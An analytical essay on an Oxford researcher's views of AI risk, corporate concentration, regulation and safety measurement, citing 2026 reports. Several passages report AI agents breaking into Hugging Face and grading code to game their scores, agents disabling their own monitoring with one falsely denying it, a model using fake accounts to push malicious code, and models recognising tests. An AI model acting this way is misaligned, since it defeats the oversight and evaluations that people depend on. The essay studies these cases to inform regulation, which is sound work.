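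Versions of this argument were still common in 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, complains about lost attention in Mills's *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026). Müller and Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, want less talk of human-level AI and more about who is responsible for existing systems, though they say they also take long-term risks seriously.

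Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), two Oxford professors writing in *Expert Comment*, argue instead that since AI companies are warning of existential risks from their own technology, the public that funds and fuels it should insist on more than promises of economic growth. Their argument is compatible with Osborne's view on extinction.

Ball makes the sharpest accusation in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling AI doom a story that the industry itself has imposed. The accusation has some merit when a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful and then sells it, but it fits Osborne's paper badly. She and her co-authors published the paper shortly before ChatGPT came out, and Cohen and Hutter's suggestions included one that few AI companies would want, a possible ban on agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation around humans.

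Osborne has never treated the two kinds of harm as alternatives. In the interview where she discussed pandemics, she also said that AI had already led to wrongful arrests and to people being denied welfare benefits. Her comparison with corporations puts her fairly close to the DAIR statement, because she worries about how AI connects to social and economic systems as well as about the technology itself. The main difference is that she thinks the AI itself could become the ruthless party.

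Osborne's position that both present harms and extinction risk matter doesn't tell a regulator with a limited budget what to do first. Some measures help with both, such as outside audits and liability for harm, and the pause letter calls for these. Others help with only one, and an inspector who spends a year checking a welfare algorithm can't spend it testing whether a model would escape its developers' control. Choosing between them is hard because wrongful arrests have known victims, while nobody has a calibrated probability for extinction.

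### The agent incidents of 2026

By September 2026, some commentators thought events had settled the matter. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) treats a series of reports about AI's destructive power as a reason to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively".

The largest incident was in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own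 research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

This looks a lot like the behaviour in the reward paper, since the agents targeted the process that measured their success. But it doesn't show whether Cohen or Turner is right. The agents may have treated the score as their goal, or training may have rewarded attention to graders so often that it became a habit. A better test would be to repeatedly offer such agents, in unfamiliar settings, a choice between getting a high score without doing the task and finishing the task without getting a score.

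The agents of 2026 also got caught, which is somewhat reassuring, but the agent in the paper would have tried to avoid that. Cohen says in the podcast that an agent too weak to take over would be shut down if it did anything that looked bad, so misbehaving early would be a poor strategy. If he is right about more capable agents, a year without incidents wouldn't show that they were safe.

Two later cases fit Osborne's looser claim about slightly wrong goals. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

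Osborne's critics can also cite the incidents. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). That is a present-day failure of corporate accountability, much like those the DAIR statement describes. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it foreseeably resulted from inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The attack harmed Hugging Face immediately, and the same failure of control is evidence about what more capable agents might do.

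The incidents provide much less evidence about extinction. The agents broke into computers and coordinated in large numbers without anyone telling them to. But according to METR, they were motivated by a test score, not power over people. The full argument also requires a future system to keep control while people try to take it back, and a break-in at one company is weak evidence that any system could.

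## Who should control AI, and how it should be regulated and tested

In 2023 Osborne argued mainly that a few technology companies had too much control over AI and that governments should take some of it back. By 2026 she was writing more about measurement, which bears on the earlier argument because a government that wants to restrain a company has to be able to tell whether the company's systems are safe.

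### Competition and concentration

Osborne told the Commons committee that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had put dangerous competitive pressure on other large firms. She said Google was now willing to "recalibrate" how much risk it took when releasing AI tools. According to Computer Weekly, she saw this as the start of a race to the bottom in safeguards. A company that spends longer on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, while much of the harm from skipping tests falls on other people.

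Her example was a public demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard that went wrong and sharply lowered the company's share price. The example is awkward because the investors who sold gave Google a reason to be more careful. It supports her argument only if investors notice some failures, such as a chatbot's mistake in front of the press, but miss others, such as a wrongly refused benefit claim, which probably costs the developer nothing.

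She also objects to how few organisations can do advanced AI research. Over about ten years, big technology firms hired university researchers "wholesale", and the field came to depend on large amounts of data, computing power and engineering staff that only those firms had. She thinks their lead reinforces itself, because a company that already has a great deal of information can use AI to tailor its products to each region, while smaller rivals without the same data or computers struggle to keep up.

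The evidence since then mostly supports her on competition, with one exception. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the agent incidents of 2026, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Competing companies can therefore slow down, though these two did so after things had gone wrong. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for voluntary slowdowns and for shared safety thresholds enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. His call for enforcement suggests that he doesn't trust every lab to slow down voluntarily.

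### What she would do about it

Osborne wants technical standards for transparency and reliability. Under such standards, a public authority that used an algorithm to pick out benefit claimants for investigation might have to publish the algorithm's error rate and give each claimant a reason. Her University of Oxford profile mentions Dutch tax authorities, who used algorithms to prosecute claimants. The standards are probably her most practical proposal, even allowing for Mind Foundry's commercial interest in them, because an authority can check past decisions against what turned out to be true. A reliability standard is harder to write for a general chatbot, which people use for thousands of things.

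She also wants to prohibit the most harmful practices, and in 2023 she pointed to the European Union's proposed AI Act. The Act, now law, bans certain kinds of social scoring and the building of face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, among other things. A ban on a particular use is fairly easy to understand and doesn't require the regulator to work out how the model reaches its answers. But it does little about a general system whose dangerous behaviour nobody intended.

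Her other remedies would give people outside the big companies more resources, such as better access to computing power for public institutions. A university team could then train its own medium-sized models or run safety experiments that no company wants to pay for. It could still lose its best people to companies that pay several times as much, so more computing power would solve only part of the problem she describes.

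Another is the data trust, in which trustees manage information on behalf of the people it concerns. If a million patients put their records into one, the trustees could let a university study them for signs of disease but refuse access to an insurer. This would work best for data that companies don't yet have, and would do much less about text that developers have already copied from the web.

Osborne also wants governments to restrict what AI companies can patent, because she thinks patents hold back useful work. This looks like the weakest of her proposals, at least for the most advanced models. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, but the leading developers protect much of their work by keeping it secret. When Anthropic let METR examine its research, it removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment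 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Restricting patents would not have made that information public, and it might push companies towards more secrecy.

### The case against her

Osborne accepts that the private sector developed almost all of the most influential AI technologies, and an opponent could start from there. Training the largest models costs a great deal, and investors pay for it because they expect to keep the profits. If the state makes companies share their advantages, there may be less to share. The opponent could add that delay also harms people. If a tool for spotting cancer works, some patients get a late diagnosis every month that a regulator spends on paperwork.

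Regulation could even strengthen the companies Osborne wants to weaken. Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with a new standard costs £5 million a year. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in £50 billion, but half for a start-up that brings in £10 million. Osborne could reply that the rules should get stricter as systems get more powerful, which would spare most small firms. The exceptions would be small firms with powerful models, which she would want to regulate anyway.

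Wider access to powerful AI would also mean more groups that could misuse it or lose control of it. According to the university profile, Osborne worries about criminals who clone a voice from social media and phone the victim's parents for money, and about AI that could help design an exceptionally lethal virus.

This conflicts with her wish to open AI up, though less than it first appears. None of the remedies she listed in 2023 would require a company to publish its model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Outsiders can also test a model without getting the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. After the parties approved the code, the weights and test questions, both encrypted, went into a secure area of Google's hardware,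 which kept the questions from Google and the weights from the institute.

The conflict is harder to avoid if public institutions try to build models as powerful as the companies' own. A publicly funded lab would face different pressures than a listed company does, but it would still be competing in the race, and politicians might want it to win. Osborne would do better to recommend using public computing power for testing and for systems that citizens need but companies neglect, which would also fit what she says in the profile about funding AI that serves citizens.

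### The race with China

In June 2020, Frey and Osborne published an article in Foreign Affairs titled *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance*. At the time, many commentators thought that China's huge supply of data would carry it past the United States. The article's claim is relevant to regulation because opponents of regulation often say that it would hand China the lead in AI.

The title has been accurate so far. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). But Chinese models have narrowed the gap, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington considered distillation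 the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The argument that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race to China depends on whether Chinese companies mostly copy or make their own advances. If they depend heavily on copying, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, and the argument would be much weaker. Osborne's later remarks are more about keeping the peace than winning the race. In the profile she worries about Taiwan, which makes the chips behind most AI development, and wants funding for ways to ease the tension.

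### Why she now emphasises measurement

In September 2026 Osborne and Fazl Barez published a comment on the urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Osborne explains her own reasons in more detail on her Future of Life Institute page.

An example illustrates her complaint about single benchmark scores. If one model gets 82% on a 500-question test and another gets 80%, the test gives little reason to prefer the first, because chance alone gives each score a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. That margin also doesn't account for the possibility that the questions are a poor guide to real use.

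Osborne thinks that a useful safety claim should be calibrated, open to audit, and explicit about its assumptions and when it expires. She similarly thinks that "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take some precaution if its models reach a certain level of ability, are only as good as the monitoring used to determine whether the models have reached that level.

The following calculation is an illustration, not Osborne's own. Suppose a system passes all 100 of its tests, and the evaluator started with a uniform prior, treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A system with failure rate p passes all 100 tests with probability (1 − p)^100. By Bayesian inference, the expected failure rate is 1/102, or about 1%. The probability that the true rate is above x is (1 − x)^101, which falls to 5% when x is about 2.9%, so the evaluator can be 95% sure that the rate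 is below about 2.9%.

After 100 clean tests, a system that a million people use in a day would still be expected to fail about 9,800 times that day, with an upper bound of about 29,000. Nobody will mind if the failures are clumsy sentences, but 100 tests are nowhere near enough if they are dangerous medical answers.

| Clean tests that count as evidence | Expected failure rate | 95% upper bound | Expected failures in a million uses |
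|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 500,000 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 24% | 83,000 |
| 100 | 0.98% | 2.9% | 9,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.00003% | 0.0001% | 0.3 |

The evaluator might reasonably start with a better opinion of the system. If experience with earlier models counted as much as another 98 clean tests, the expected rate would fall to 0.5%. But this works only if the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when a company has just changed how it trains its models.

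The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it behaves well because it recognises a test, passing that test is no evidence of how it will behave with customers. If it recognises 90 of the 100 tests, only the other ten count as evidence, and the expected failure rate rises from about 1% to more than 8%. If it recognises them all, the expected failure rate returns to the uniform prior's 50%.

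### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's cars did something similar, and engineers call such software a defeat device. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to AI models that behave differently under evaluation, and argues that training pressure alone can produce this behavior. This strengthens Osborne's comparison between AI and corporations, though Volkswagen cheated deliberately and an AI developer might create a defeat device unintentionally.

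A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has detected that its actions have no real consequences. Evaluators therefore can't simply mark every score down to be safe.

Even experts with good access find it hard to tell what a test result means. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Customers are safer if training explains it, but may not be if the models behaved better because they were aware of the test.

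Evaluators can make their tests more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an experiment that measured, in three ways, how far OpenAI's GPT-5.2 noticed or reacted to being tested. In simulated deployment, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use, much closer than in traditional tests.

This is an improvement, but it may help least with the worst risks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in practice. So a model put in charge of a power station would have good reason to suspect it was being tested, however realistic the setting looked.

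*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) adds the objection that the competitive pressures that shape AI models also shape the tests, and that developers end up training models to do well on whatever evaluators measure. Better statistics won't fix this if companies choose the tests and can train on them. Someone independent has to write new tests and keep them secret, so Osborne still needs her 2023 argument for public institutions.

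### Rules and audits in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards the control Osborne asked for. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

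Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over agents that had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the law would not apply to the experiments in which the agents escaped, though it would apply to a finished product.

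The United States relies on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

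Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, doubts there is much to audit yet. She says companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should first produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Otherwise nobody can tell a good evaluator from one that is merely friendly to the companies. This usefully corrects Osborne, whose standard for a safety claim assumes that somebody has enough evidence to calibrate it.

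Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly meets Osborne's standard. It presents its misalignment argument as numbered claims and lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and outsiders can check their calibration only if the company ties them to numbers. On automated research, the risk Osborne most wants to measure, the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report's treatment as less formal.

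METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows why claims need expiry dates. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A conclusion that depends on limited ability can fail as soon as a company releases a better model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 less than three weeks after the review came out on 20 October.

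The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR had much fuller access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions from that assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

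That assessment bears on Osborne's point about if-then commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is of limited use if the company and its evaluator can't agree months later on whether it was crossed.

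Publishing everything would let other scientists judge for themselves, as Cotra wants, but it could help rival developers move faster. Osborne has reason to want both openness and caution. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence in confidence could ease this problem, and the Commission could become such a regulator under its new powers. It would need staff who could argue with Anthropic's researchers about what the evidence means, and the big technology firms have spent years hiring such people away from public institutions.
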